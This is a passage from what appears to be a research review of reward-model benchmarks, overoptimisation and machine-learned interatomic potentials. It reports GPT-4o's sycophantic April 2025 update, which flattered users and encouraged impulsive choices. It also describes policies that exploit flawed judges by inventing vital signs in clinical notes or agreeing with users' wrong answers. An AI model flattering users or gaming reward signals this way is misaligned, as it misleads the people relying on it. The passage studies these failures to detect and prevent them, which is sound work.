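Kim and colleagues also recommend using the degree of overoptimisation as a tool for designing benchmarks, but not as the end goal, because benchmark designs whose scores correlated extremely highly with it had a comparatively low correlation with some measures of downstream performance. One plausible reason is that a policy can avoid overoptimisation by barely changing. A reward model with low reward variance would change the policy little and so do little damage or good, but a benchmark built only to predict damage would rate it highly.

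### Ranking errors that do little harm

Ordinary accuracy counts every misranked pair equally. Shang and colleagues argue that this is too crude, because some errors hardly affect training and others speed it up. They base this on how policy gradient methods, such as PPO, move probability between answers.

In the simplest version of their model, the policy gives each answer y a probability π(y) proportional to the exponential of an adjustable number, its logit. There is one prompt, a finite set of answers, and no similarity between answers that would make one rise with another. Training then changes the logit at the rate

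π(y) · (r(y) − V)

where r(y) is the learned reward and V is the policy's current average learned reward. An answer gains ground only if its reward is above average, and it gains slowly if it is rare.

Two kinds of error are therefore nearly harmless. The first is a wrong score that is still below V, because the answer does not gain probability. The exception is the best answer, which should gain it. The second is an error on an answer that the starting policy almost never gives, because the answer's low probability reduces its effect on training.

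The second result is consistent with the earlier worked example, in which bad answers with a probability of 0.001 took over the policy, because the two assume different lengths of training. Shang and colleagues prove their result for a fixed training time, and the probability below which an error is guaranteed to be harmless shrinks exponentially as that time grows. The worked example assumes that training runs to completion. A rare overrated answer that does no harm in a short run can therefore still take over the policy if training continues long enough.

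A reward-model error can even help when it lowers the score of a mediocre answer. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 0.05, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.5, and all other answers have a reward of −1. The average reward is then zero. If the policy trains on the true reward, the mediocre answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, while the best answer's grows at 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. The mediocre answer becomes more probable, and the best answer at first becomes less probable.

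Now suppose the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1. The average falls to −0.9, the best answer's logit grows at 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095, and the mediocre answer's logit falls, so the policy moves directly towards the best answer. Shang and colleagues simulated this example and observed the same behaviour. They also prove that the delay caused by a mediocre answer can be arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough.

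The same mechanism makes it harmful to score a common bad answer as mediocre, because the policy can stall on that answer even though the best answer still has the highest learned reward.

An experiment with a real language model supports the mechanism. Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow two instructions at once, such as starting with a verb and making each word begin with the next letter of the alphabet. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, giving half credit for each could teach it only the easy one. Rewarding only fully correct answers could teach it both, but in about half the runs it learned neither. For other instruction pairs, half credit worked well despite unequal difficulty, so the theory does not predict every case.

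These errors help only by speeding up training. A policy that reaches the exact tilt gains nothing from a wrong score on a mediocre answer, but developers stop training long before that point, so the speed of training affects the policy they get.

### Harm-aware accuracy on four policies

Shang and colleagues used the theory to define a new measure, harm-aware accuracy. For each prompt, they sample ten answers from the starting policy and average their learned rewards. A reward model passes a test example if every rejected answer scores below either the preferred answer or this average. For example, if the preferred answer scores 1, the rejected answer scores 2 and the average is 3, then the reward model fails on ordinary accuracy but passes on harm-aware accuracy, because optimisation would not make either answer more likely. A reward model can also pass when it underrates the best answer,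 a leniency that the theory does not support.

They tested both measures with 13 published reward models and four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters. They trained the policies with RLOO, a lighter alternative to PPO, using a small KL penalty. The reward model ArmoRM served as the judge and also labelled the test pairs. The table gives rank correlations calculated from their reported results. In the first three columns, policy quality is the gain in ArmoRM's score. In the last column, it is how often a GPT model preferred the trained policy's answers to the original policy's.

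| Starting policy | Accuracy on training prompts | Harm-aware accuracy on training prompts | RewardBench 2 accuracy | RewardBench 2 accuracy, GPT judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | −0.24 | −0.39 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.40 | −0.40 | −0.35 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | −0.89 | −0.89 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.85 |

Harm-aware accuracy did better than ordinary accuracy on both Llama policies, slightly better on OLMo and no better on Qwen. None of its four correlations is distinguishable from zero. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation can still be weak or negative, and that the new measure captures only part of what makes a reward model effective. They suggest that this is because a ranking of answers contains only coarse information about the true reward, and because benchmarks often lack the prompts and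 answers that matter. Giving more weight to answers the policy was likely to produce did not help consistently, although the theory suggests it should.

A developer would also choose a different reward model depending on the measure. The reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy was the best of the 13 for both Llama policies. For OLMo, choosing the same model would have lost 22% of the largest available gain, and for Qwen the top-scoring model would have lost 3%. Choosing by ordinary accuracy would have lost 26% and 18% on the two Llama policies, 16% on OLMo and 3% on Qwen. The Llama result depends on a single reward model, so it is weak evidence for harm-aware accuracy in general.

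Of the measures compared, RewardBench 2 accuracy predicted policy quality worst. Shang and colleagues describe the correlation as negative, though it was slightly positive on Qwen. Choosing the reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 accuracy would have lost 28% and 24% of the largest gain on the two Llama policies, 25% on OLMo and 6% on Qwen. On OLMo, this would have selected the worst of the 13 reward models. Shang and colleagues attribute the poor results to the benchmark's prompts, which differ from those used in training.

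Official leaderboard scores, which exist for 11 of the 13 reward models, give similar correlations: −0.41 and −0.35 on the Llama policies, −0.86 on OLMo and +0.33 on Qwen. Relabelling the benchmark with ArmoRM's preferences therefore does not explain the results. Neither does using ArmoRM to judge the policies, since the correlation on OLMo was also −0.89 with the GPT judge.

That OLMo figure is well outside the range expected by chance, but the choice of reward model made only a modest difference. All 13 reward models improved the OLMo policy, and the worst achieved about three quarters of the best one's gain. A developer who relied on the benchmark would still have improved the policy, but by less than the best reward model would have.

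The Qwen result with the GPT judge, 0.85, is equally far from chance in the opposite direction. Ten of the Qwen policies had win rates between 94.6% and 96.5%, too close together to rank reliably on 500 prompts. However, the three reward models that were least accurate on the benchmark did produce the three lowest win rates. Qwen3-1.7B-Base was the only policy without instruction tuning, and most of its gains were far larger than those of the other policies. A reward model's general ability to judge answer quality may help more when the policy has not yet learned basic instruction following.

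### RewardBench 2 under best-of-n

RewardBench 2 seems to predict policy quality better under best-of-n, as its developers, Malik and colleagues, had found. The model-family effect they observed with PPO cannot explain the reversed order on OLMo, because none of the 13 reward models there was built on OLMo.

Zhou and colleagues provide an independent check using best-of-n sampling. Their benchmark, PRMB, covers cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured form of counselling, in cases that run over six sessions. In each example, the preferred reply is the counsellor's own from the source case, and the rejected replies are model-written with deliberate, subtle faults, such as failing to listen. Three licensed practitioners, working separately on 200 pairs, chose the benchmark's preferred reply 86%, 92% and 94% of the time.

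To test whether the benchmark predicts performance, Zhou and colleagues drew 16 replies per prompt from each of four policies and used each reward model to select one. The rank correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the selected replies was 0.70 for PRMB and 0.63 for RewardBench 2. Both are much higher than any correlation Shang and colleagues found for reinforcement learning with ArmoRM as the judge.

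The reported p-values, 0.036 and 0.067, imply that only nine reward models were compared. The approximate 95% confidence intervals for the correlations are 0.07 to 0.93 for PRMB and −0.05 to 0.91 for RewardBench 2, so the data do not establish that PRMB is the better predictor. Swapping two neighbouring reward models in one benchmark's ranking would be enough to produce the difference between the two correlations, if those models were four places apart in the downstream ranking.

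The measure of quality also favours PRMB. Zhou and colleagues used BERTScore, an automatic measure of text similarity, to compare each selected reply with the counsellor's actual reply. In PRMB, the correct answer is the same kind of reply, so a reward model that prefers a counsellor's typical phrasing would do well on both. The researchers acknowledge that BERTScore does not fully capture whether a reply is therapeutically appropriate. Their result therefore shows that two related tests agree, but it is weaker evidence that either identifies good counselling.

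### A benchmark of personal preferences

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested both methods of optimisation. Their benchmark contains 2,830 questions, each with criteria for what the particular user wants from an answer. For each question, a language model, Gemini-3-Flash, wrote one answer to meet the criteria and another to avoid them. Human raters gave both kinds of answer high marks for general quality, so the benchmark follows the first of Kim and colleagues' lessons fairly closely. But rejected answers averaged between 4.3 and 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.9 or more for preferred ones, and a simple classifier could tell the two apart from style alone up to 65% of the time.

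Ma and colleagues optimised a policy with only 0.5 billion parameters against six reward models, using best-of-16 sampling and PPO without a KL penalty. A 32-billion-parameter judge then scored the answers by each user's criteria. The table averages the results over three subject areas.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Quality with best-of-16 | Quality with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
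| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8% | 0.189 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |
| None (starting policy) | | 0.136 | 0.136 |

The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and policy quality was 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO. Two older personalised benchmarks had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. Ma and colleagues conclude that accuracy on their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy, but these figures fall far short of supporting that. With six reward models, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, and neither 0.26 nor 0.37 is close. They defend the rankings with narrow confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy, but those intervals reflect the number of test questions and don't reduce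 the uncertainty in the correlation, which comes from the small number of reward models.

Most of the mismatch comes from one reward model, InternLM2-1.8B, which also did very well on OLMo and very badly elsewhere. It was barely more accurate than guessing but produced the second-best policy under both methods. Without it, the correlations would be 0.70 for best-of-n and 0.90 for PPO. There is no good reason to exclude it, but a result that depends so much on one reward model is weak evidence about reward models in general. The reward model that was most accurate on the benchmark did, however, produce the best policy under both methods.

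The reward models ranked in almost the same order under both methods. Best-of-16 improved on the starting policy with every reward model in all three subject areas, but with PPO, four of the six policies scored below the starting policy in at least one area. The policy trained with InternLM2-20B scored below 0.01 in two areas. A study that used only best-of-n would not have revealed this failure, because InternLM2-20B still improved on the starting policy there, though by less than the other five reward models.

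### What could reconcile the results

Chance is part of the explanation. The interval around PRMB's correlation of 0.70 includes values close to zero, and correlations calculated from six reward models are compatible with almost any true value. But chance cannot explain the difference between RewardBench 2's correlations of −0.89 on OLMo and 0.85 on Qwen under the GPT judge.

How closely the test matches the use probably explains more. Zhou and colleagues tested and used their reward models on the same kind of counselling prompt, and judged quality by closeness to the same kind of reply. Ma and colleagues scored the optimised policies on the benchmark's own questions and criteria. Shang and colleagues found that, when ArmoRM judged the results, ordinary accuracy on the training prompts had a higher correlation with policy quality than RewardBench 2 accuracy did for all four policies. But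 even with matched prompts the correlations were only −0.21 to 0.34, so matching is not sufficient.

The method of optimisation may explain some of the remaining differences in results, since RewardBench 2 predicted policy quality well in both best-of-n comparisons but poorly in most of the reinforcement learning ones. However, those studies also used different policies, prompts and judges. Ma and colleagues held these constant and found no advantage for best-of-n, but they tested too few reward models to settle the question.

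A more decisive study would take a few dozen reward models and several starting policies, optimise each policy against each reward model by both methods, and measure the reward models' accuracy on matched and unmatched prompts. It would need a judge that had not supplied the benchmark's labels. Until someone runs such a study, a developer can reasonably use a benchmark to discard the weakest reward models, but should test the rest by training the intended policy. Even discarding carries some risk, because a low score would have ruled out InternLM2-1.8B, which was among the best reward models for OLMo and for the personalised questions.

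### A deployed update that passed its tests

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI described what went wrong in a May 2025 post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

The update looked good in offline evaluations, and the small number of users who received it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and no evaluation used in the launch decision measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive test results than to the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

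OpenAI's update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user trial was poorly suited to revealing the problem because it also measured whether people liked the answers. The testers' unease was a more independent check, but it was not quantified.

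The case resembles overoptimisation because training improved a measure of approval while the quality OpenAI wanted got worse. But OpenAI did not publish the reward models' accuracy or a record of learned and true reward during training. It also changed several things at once and released no comparison that isolated the new signal. People outside the company therefore cannot tell how much of the failure came from a reward model's errors, how much from the way OpenAI combined its signals, and how much from users' sincere preference for flattery.

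## Experiments that change the model or its data

A ranking of finished models cannot show why some fail, because the models usually differ in many ways at once. GemNet-T and NequIP, for example, differ in architecture, speed and accuracy. An intervention changes one thing about a single model, such as how it computes forces or which examples it learns from. If the test error stays about the same while stability changes, the error does not measure whatever the change affected. If both improve, the evidence is weaker, because the lower error might explain the better stability.

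### Deriving forces from an energy

A potential that predicts forces directly avoids computing the derivative of an energy, a step that typically makes each evaluation two to three times slower. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, examined what simulations lose by skipping this step. They trained two versions of the PET architecture on liquid water. The force error was 19.4 meV/Å for the version that derives forces from an energy and 24.8 meV/Å for the version that predicts them directly.

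In simulations without a thermostat, the version that derives forces from the energy kept a steady temperature, while the version that predicts forces directly heated up by about 7 K per picosecond. ORB, a pretrained potential that also predicts forces directly, heated up about ten times faster than that, though it had not been trained on this water dataset.

If atoms move and later return to their starting positions, forces derived from an energy do no net work on them. Directly predicted forces can do a little work on every such loop, and that energy accumulates as heat.

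Bigi and colleagues measure this fault by testing a symmetry. When forces are derived from an energy, moving atom j changes the force on atom i exactly as moving atom i changes the force on atom j. In the direct version of PET, the part of these responses that broke the symmetry was 0.4% as large as the responses overall, but for atoms about 6 Å apart it was comparable in size to the response. Forces between distant atoms are weak, so errors in them add little to the average force error.

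The direct version's force error was 28% higher, so this comparison alone does not show that the heating occurred because the forces were not derived from an energy. But a potential that derives its forces from a smooth energy surface conserves energy no matter how inaccurate it is, so a larger error alone would not cause steady heating. The eSEN version with direct forces also failed to conserve energy, despite its slightly lower error.

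A thermostat can remove the excess heat, but using one has a drawback. The table shows how many kelvin the temperatures were above or below the 300 K target. A local thermostat adjusts each atom separately, while a global one rescales all velocities together. A shorter time means a stronger thermostat.

| Potential | Thermostat | All atoms | Hydrogen | Oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PET, direct forces | local, 1,000 fs | +12.8 | +11.2 | +16.2 |
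| PET, direct forces | local, 100 fs | +1.4 | +1.3 | +1.6 |
| PET, direct forces | local, 10 fs | +0.1 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| PET, direct forces | global, 10 fs | +0.3 | −4.4 | +9.9 |
| ORB, direct forces | global, 10 fs | +1.0 | +36.2 | −70 |
| PET, energy-derived forces | global, 10 fs | +0.1 | −0.4 | +1.0 |

The strongest local thermostat held the right temperature but slowed diffusion about fivefold. The simulation then needs more steps to sample as many independent arrangements of atoms, which cancels the speed advantage of predicting forces directly. The global thermostat barely slowed diffusion, but it could not correct heating that differed between elements. With ORB, the average temperature was only 1 K too high, but the oxygen atoms were 70 K too cold.

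Direct forces also make relaxation less reliable. An optimiser normally follows the forces until they vanish, but forces without an underlying energy can keep pushing atoms around a loop. In tests on a water structure, an inaccurate direct-force potential failed completely. Accurate ones reached a stable arrangement, most reliably with a method that resembles cooling the system to zero temperature. With a method that estimates the curvature of the energy surface, the remaining forces fluctuated so much that it was hard to tell when to stop.

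Bigi and colleagues therefore propose using both kinds of force. They trained one model to predict an energy and direct forces together. The simulation moves the atoms with the direct forces, which are faster to compute, and at every eighth step it applies a correction based on the energy-derived forces. The results were practically indistinguishable from those of a simulation with energy-derived forces throughout, and the simulation ran nearly as fast as one with direct forces alone. The mixed model's direct forces had an error of 26.7 meV/Å, higher than that of the purely direct version, but the simulation did not heat up.

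Force error can be insensitive to mistakes in slow motions. Suppose the atoms' motions behave like independent springs with different frequencies. At a given temperature, every spring has the same average potential energy, but for equal masses, its mean squared force grows with the square of its frequency. A bond vibration with ten times the frequency of a collective motion therefore has a hundred times the mean squared force. As a result, fast vibrations dominate the forces in the training data, while diffusion and structural rearrangement depend on slow motions.

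### Pre-training on other structures

In *Beyond Force Metrics*, Maheshwari, Ock and colleagues (2025) varied whether a potential was pretrained. They trained one GemNet-T model only on 9,500 aspirin structures. They took another that was already trained on two million structures of molecules on catalyst surfaces and continued training it on the same aspirin data.

The pre-trained model and the other model both reached a force error of about 5 meV/Å, differing by roughly 0.4 meV/Å. In simulations at 500 K intended to run for 300 ps, the pre-trained model stayed stable for 274 ps on average and the other for 43 ps. The study's abstract describes the improvement as up to threefold, but these figures, from the end of training, give an improvement of more than sixfold.

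As training on aspirin alone continued, the force error kept falling, but the simulations sometimes failed earlier. Fu and colleagues had found that SchNet's simulations of salicylic acid became more stable as the force error fell, so neither pattern is general.

The comparison has a serious flaw because the pre-trained model represented each atom with 512 numbers and the other model with 128, so the larger network could account for some or all of the improvement. Each average also comes from only three runs on a single molecule. The experiment clearly shows that two GemNet-T models with nearly equal force errors can differ greatly in stability, but it does not show that pre-training caused the difference.

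Zheng and Fung (2026), in *Improving Reliability of Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials with Physics-Informed Pretraining*, kept the architecture the same and took extra data from a much simpler source, an embedded atom model. This is a classical formula for the energy with only a few dozen adjustable parameters. It makes the energy rise steeply when atoms come close together, which a neural network may never learn from structures near equilibrium.

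They fitted the formula to the quantum-mechanical data. They then distorted the training structures by pulling neighbouring atoms together and moving others at random, and labelled the results with the formula, which takes little compute. They trained each potential first on these labels and then on the original quantum-mechanical ones. This required no new reference calculations.

They tested the potentials in 100 short simulations of 5,000 steps, each starting from a different structure. They counted runs in which two atoms came closer than half the smallest distance in the starting structure, and runs in which distances between atoms fluctuated by more than the limit they used for a solid. Each entry in the table gives the result without pre-training and then with it, in simulations at constant volume. The percentages are the share of the available training data used to train the potentials,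 and "oxides and phosphates" means crystals made of lithium, manganese, oxygen and phosphorus.

| Potential and material | Force error (meV/Å) | Runs with overlapping atoms | Runs with excessive fluctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGCNN, oxides and phosphates (100%) | 91 → 78 | 89 → 2 | 39 → 4 |
| TorchMD-NET, oxides and phosphates (10%) | 93 → 86 | 70 → 11 | 98 → 40 |
| M3GNet, oxides and phosphates (10%) | 85 → 65 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 19 |
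| TorchMD-NET, phosphorus (5%) | 201 → 203 | 9 → 6 | 42 → 24 |
| M3GNet, phosphorus (5%) | 257 → 248 | 0 → 0 | 43 → 4 |
| M3GNet, silica (10%) | 114 → 112 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 2 |

The largest reductions in overlap came with lower force errors, so changes in accuracy and stability cannot be separated in those rows. They are easier to separate in the phosphorus rows, where M3GNet's force error fell by only 4% and its energy error nearly tripled, but the number of runs with excessive fluctuation fell from 43 to 4. This count is harder to interpret than the overlaps because the phosphorus data include liquids, in which atoms normally move freely.

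Comparing pre-training with sharpness-aware minimisation gives clearer evidence. The latter is a training method that searches for parameters that can change slightly without much increase in the training loss. For TorchMD-NET on the oxides and phosphates, it produced a lower force error than pre-training did, 74 against 86 meV/Å. But 49 of its runs had overlapping atoms, compared with 11 for pre-training, so a user choosing by force error would have picked the less stable potential.

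When the M3GNet simulations of oxides and phosphates ran at constant pressure instead, pre-training again cut the overlaps from 100 to 0, but 82 runs still fluctuated excessively. The simulations also lasted only 5 or 10 ps, so they tested for little beyond early collapse.

### Building close contacts into the training data

The same gap in the data appears in hot liquids. In *Stable Machine Learning Potentials for Liquid Metals via Dataset Engineering*, Tai, Ogbebor and Freitas (2026) first trained a copper potential in the usual way, on snapshots from DFT simulations between 100 and 2,500 K. Simulations with this potential ran normally near the melting point (1,358 K) but crashed at higher temperatures, even though the training data covered those temperatures.

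Tai and colleagues then replaced the snapshots with "synthetic liquids". Atoms in a liquid metal pack closely, with about twelve nearest neighbours each, much as they do in a copper crystal, so they started from the crystal and moved each atom at random within a small sphere. The sphere's radius is a parameter α times half the distance to the nearest neighbour. The copper dataset contained only 50 such structures, with α ranging from zero to a chosen maximum. It included pairs of atoms much closer together than DFT simulations normally produce.

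The potential trained on synthetic liquids stayed stable at every temperature and system size tested. This stability depended on the maximum α, which controlled the amount of disorder in the training data. Simulations failed above about 800 K with a maximum of 0.2 and above about 2,000 K with 0.3. With larger values, they were stable even at the highest temperature.

On test structures from cool simulations, the potential with a maximum α of 0.3 had force errors similar to those of the more stable potentials, so a test limited to these structures would not have revealed its lower stability. On hotter test structures, more disorder in the training data reduced the force error, up to a point. The choice of test structures therefore mattered as well as the choice of measure.

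Tai and colleagues also added a fixed repulsive term for atoms closer together than any pair in the training data. This complicates the comparison, because changing the dataset also changed the distance at which the term took over. The more stable potentials were still realistic. Potentials built in the same way for eight metals gave densities and diffusivities within the scatter of experimental values, and with one common DFT method their melting points were within about 6% of experiment.

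In the copper simulations that failed, the number of atoms multiplied by the time to failure also stayed roughly constant. Tai and colleagues explain this by supposing that each collision between atoms has a small chance of starting a collapse. A potential that lasts 1 ns on average with 100 atoms would then last only 10 ps with 10,000, so a stable run of a small system is weak evidence that a large one will be stable. The earlier result for DeepPot-SE, which failed much sooner in a larger box of water, points in the same direction.

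### Training on the simulation's own failures

Synthetic liquids and embedded atom models require someone to guess which arrangements will cause problems. In *Stability-Aware Training of Machine Learning Force Fields with Differentiable Boltzmann Estimators*, Raja, Amin and colleagues (2024) instead use simulations to find them. Their method, StABlE, starts with a potential trained in the usual way and then alternates between two phases.

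In the first phase, the program runs many copies of a simulation in parallel (128 for aspirin). It checks them at intervals against a stability rule and freezes any that have failed. Once a set fraction have failed, it rewinds the failed copies to the previous check, so that they are about to fail again.

The second phase corrects the potential. The program runs each copy forward from its rewound state and averages an observable whose correct value is known. For aspirin, this was the distribution of distances between atoms, because most failures involved overstretched bonds. The program adjusts the potential slightly to bring the average closer to the known value, resets the copies to the same near-failure states, and repeats until few of them fail. It then searches for new failures.

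The quantity to minimise is

(simulated average of g − known value of g)² + λ · (error on the original quantum-mechanical data)

where g is the observable. The second term is necessary because many different energy functions can produce the same average. It uses only the original training structures, so nobody has to run DFT on the failed ones.

To make the adjustment, the program must know how the average of g changes with each parameter θ of the potential. Differentiating through thousands of simulation steps takes a lot of memory and is numerically unstable. Raja and colleagues use the Boltzmann distribution instead, which gives

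d⟨g⟩/dθ = −Cov(g, dÊ/dθ) / kT

where ⟨g⟩ is the average of g and Cov is the covariance over sampled arrangements. If g measures bond stretching, and increasing θ raises the energy of arrangements with stretched bonds, the covariance is positive and the average stretching falls. The formula is closely related to the policy gradients of reinforcement learning, as Raja and colleagues note. It assumes samples from equilibrium, which short runs from near-failure states may not supply, so in practice it is probably an approximation.

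In a large system, a failure may begin with one or two molecules and hardly affect a global average. For water, Raja and colleagues therefore applied the formula to individual molecules, with the average oxygen-hydrogen bond length as the observable.

| | Before StABlE | After StABlE |
|---|---|---|
| Aspirin (SchNet): median stable time | 42 ps | 602 ps |
| Water (GemNet-T): runs reaching 1 ns | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
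| Water (GemNet-T): diffusivity (reference 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ m²/s) | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

Both potentials were trained on only 1,000 reference structures. On aspirin, StABlE made SchNet more stable than conventional training on 50,000 structures did. Simulations with conventionally trained potentials still failed when the time step was one tenth as long.

The energy and force errors on held-out structures rose slightly, even though the stable time for aspirin rose fourteenfold. Among these experiments, this is the strongest evidence that stability can depend on something the test error does not measure. Raja and colleagues regard the extra error as minor because it was typically within the range of DFT's own error.

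The aspirin results suggest that StABlE did not achieve stability by restricting the molecule to a few safe shapes, which some alanine dipeptide runs had appeared to do. StABlE preserved the typical pattern of atomic velocities over time, which was not used in training. The potential also remained more stable at 350 K and 700 K, although the failures used in training had all occurred at 500 K. For water, the diffusivity improved even though StABlE training had used only bond length.

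Stable times from this study are not directly comparable with those in *Forces are not Enough*, which used a different stability criterion. In that paper, simulations using GemNet-T trained on 1,000 water structures stayed stable for 6 ps. In this study, simulations using the same architecture stayed stable for a median of 312 ps before any correction. The difference in criteria may explain part of the gap.

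### Labelling answers that optimisation will favour

Active learning is the more common way to train a potential on its own failures. It fixed MACE's failures but not Allegro's on the cadmium selenide cluster. Zheng and Fung consider its repeated retraining and reference calculations too computationally demanding.

For reward models, the equivalent is to label answers from the optimised policy. Dandapanthula and colleagues ask which answers to label if the developer can afford only one small batch before the final training run. They start with a cheap judge, often a language model with written scoring criteria. Experts label a few answers, and the developer uses the labels to correct the judge, then trains the policy against the corrected judge.

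The coverage bound implies that labels should cover every answer that some plausible trained policy might produce often. To decide which policies are plausible without knowing the true reward, Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that both the true reward and the corrected judge lie within a set distance of the original judge. For each answer y, let m(y) be the highest probability that any policy optimised for a reward within that distance gives to y. Their method, envelope sampling, draws answers for labelling with probability proportional to m(y).

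Making the labelling distribution ρ proportional to m minimises the worst-case coverage factor C, which is the largest value of m(y)/ρ(y). For any ρ, m(y) ≤ C · ρ(y) for every answer y. Since the probabilities ρ(y) sum to one, summing over all answers shows that C is at least the sum of m(y). When ρ is proportional to m, C equals that sum.

The developer first optimises a policy against the uncorrected judge to see where the judge's errors lead, then draws candidate answers from that policy. The program keeps each candidate with a probability that depends only on how likely the policy was to produce it, and rarer answers are more likely to be kept. If the allowed errors are large, the program discards most candidates, so Dandapanthula and colleagues also give a version that trains a policy to produce the required distribution directly.

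The adjustment towards rare answers matters when the judge makes several mistakes of different sizes. Suppose it overrates two equally rare kinds of bad answer, whose learned rewards differ by 0.5. At β = 10, the optimised policy gives the more overrated kind about 148 (e⁵) times as often as the other. Almost all the labels on that policy's answers would fall on one mistake, and once the developer corrected it, training could exploit the other. In a separate comparison, Dandapanthula and colleagues found that the adjustment was necessary in such cases.

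The method was tested on clinical notes written from transcripts of doctors' conversations with patients. The judge scored notes for completeness, so it overrated notes with invented but plausible vital signs, such as a blood pressure nobody had mentioned. A stronger language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, served as the true reward and labelled eight notes. Another model used those labels to rewrite the judge's scoring criteria.

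| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (true reward) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| After training, labels on the starting policy's notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| After training, labels chosen by envelope sampling | 1.0% | 0.658 |

In both cases, training raised the original judge's completeness score, so both policies would have looked like improvements on that score alone. Eight notes from the starting policy have only about a 12% chance of including at least one with three or more invented vital signs, which explains why those labels did not reveal the problem. Envelope sampling prevented most of the damage, but the resulting policy was hardly better than the one before training. No physician reviewed the notes, so the result also depends on how well GPT-5.6 Terra stands in for one.

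The second experiment isolates the choice of labels more cleanly. A language model answered trivia questions after the user had said they believed a wrong answer. It could give only the correct answer or the user's, so Dandapanthula and colleagues could compute the exponential tilt exactly instead of training a policy. The judge rewarded agreement with the user.

The starting policy was wrong 3.1% of the time, and optimising it against the uncorrected judge raised this to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the starting policy's answers left the error rate above 33%, but with 256 labels chosen by envelope sampling it was 2.1%. Because the starting policy was rarely wrong, most labels on its answers confirmed judgments that were already correct. About half the answers chosen by envelope sampling were wrong.

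Repeated labels on the same answers explained only part of the difference. After 58 different answers had labels, the error rate was 36.9% with answers drawn from the starting policy and 19.4% with envelope sampling. Labelling all 116 possible answers took more than 14,000 draws from the starting policy, but about 450 with envelope sampling. This ratio of about 31 is close to the theoretical prediction, which is one divided by the starting policy's error rate.

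In this deliberately simple experiment, correcting the judge on one answer changed nothing else, whereas a real reward model would generalise from its labels, which could improve or worsen its other scores. The method also assumes that the judge is not too far from the true reward, which developers typically cannot verify, as Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge.

### Updating the reward model during training

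Developers can also collect new human comparisons as the policy changes, retrain the reward model on them, and continue optimising the policy. This is the closest equivalent to active learning, and according to Gao and colleagues' formula, it should reduce overoptimisation. But every round requires new labels and another training run.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, tried to get the benefit without new labels. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers the policy computes as it processes an answer. After each training step, R2M updates only the small part of the reward model that reads these states and produces the score.

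Adding R2M to a standard reinforcement learning method raised the policy's win rate by between 5.2% and 8.0% on a benchmark of general instructions, and by 6.3% on a summarisation task. These results suggest that a reward model can work better when it tracks changes in the policy.

Unlike relabelling, R2M can reinforce the reward model's existing mistakes. For each prompt, it treats the answer with the highest current score as preferred and the one with the lowest score as rejected, even if the model overrates a bad answer. StABlE also avoids new labels, but it corrects the potential with an observable whose value is known independently, whereas R2M has no outside information about the true reward.

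### What disagreement between models can detect

Active learning for potentials often relies on an ensemble, a group of models trained for the same task. If their predictions for a structure differ widely, at least some must be wrong. Developers of reward models also use ensembles, usually averaging the scores so that an answer cannot succeed by exploiting one model's weakness.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what each use can achieve. Suppose each of J judges has an error c + uⱼ on an answer, where all the judges share c and each has its own independent uⱼ. Then

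variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) · Var(u)

Disagreement here means the variance of the judges' scores for one answer. Adding judges reduces the part of the error in their average score that they don't share, but leaves the shared part unchanged. Disagreement gives no information about the shared part, so judges can agree closely and all be wrong, or disagree widely while their average is fairly accurate.

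No calculation from the scores alone can reveal an error that all the judges share. If the true quality of some answers were higher and every judge's error on them were lower by the same amount, all the scores would be the same. Detecting a shared error therefore requires a measure of quality from outside the group.

When errors have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, J judges reduce the variance of the average as much as

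J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. Afrin and Shihab found that groups of four real judges were worth only about 1.5 by a measure of this kind. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. They measured the errors against another learned judge, however, and noise in that judge looks exactly like an error shared by all the others. The true figure may therefore be higher.

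The shared error matters more as optimisation increases. For best-of-n, Afrin and Shihab prove that the average score overstates the selected answer's quality by at most

√(2v · log n)

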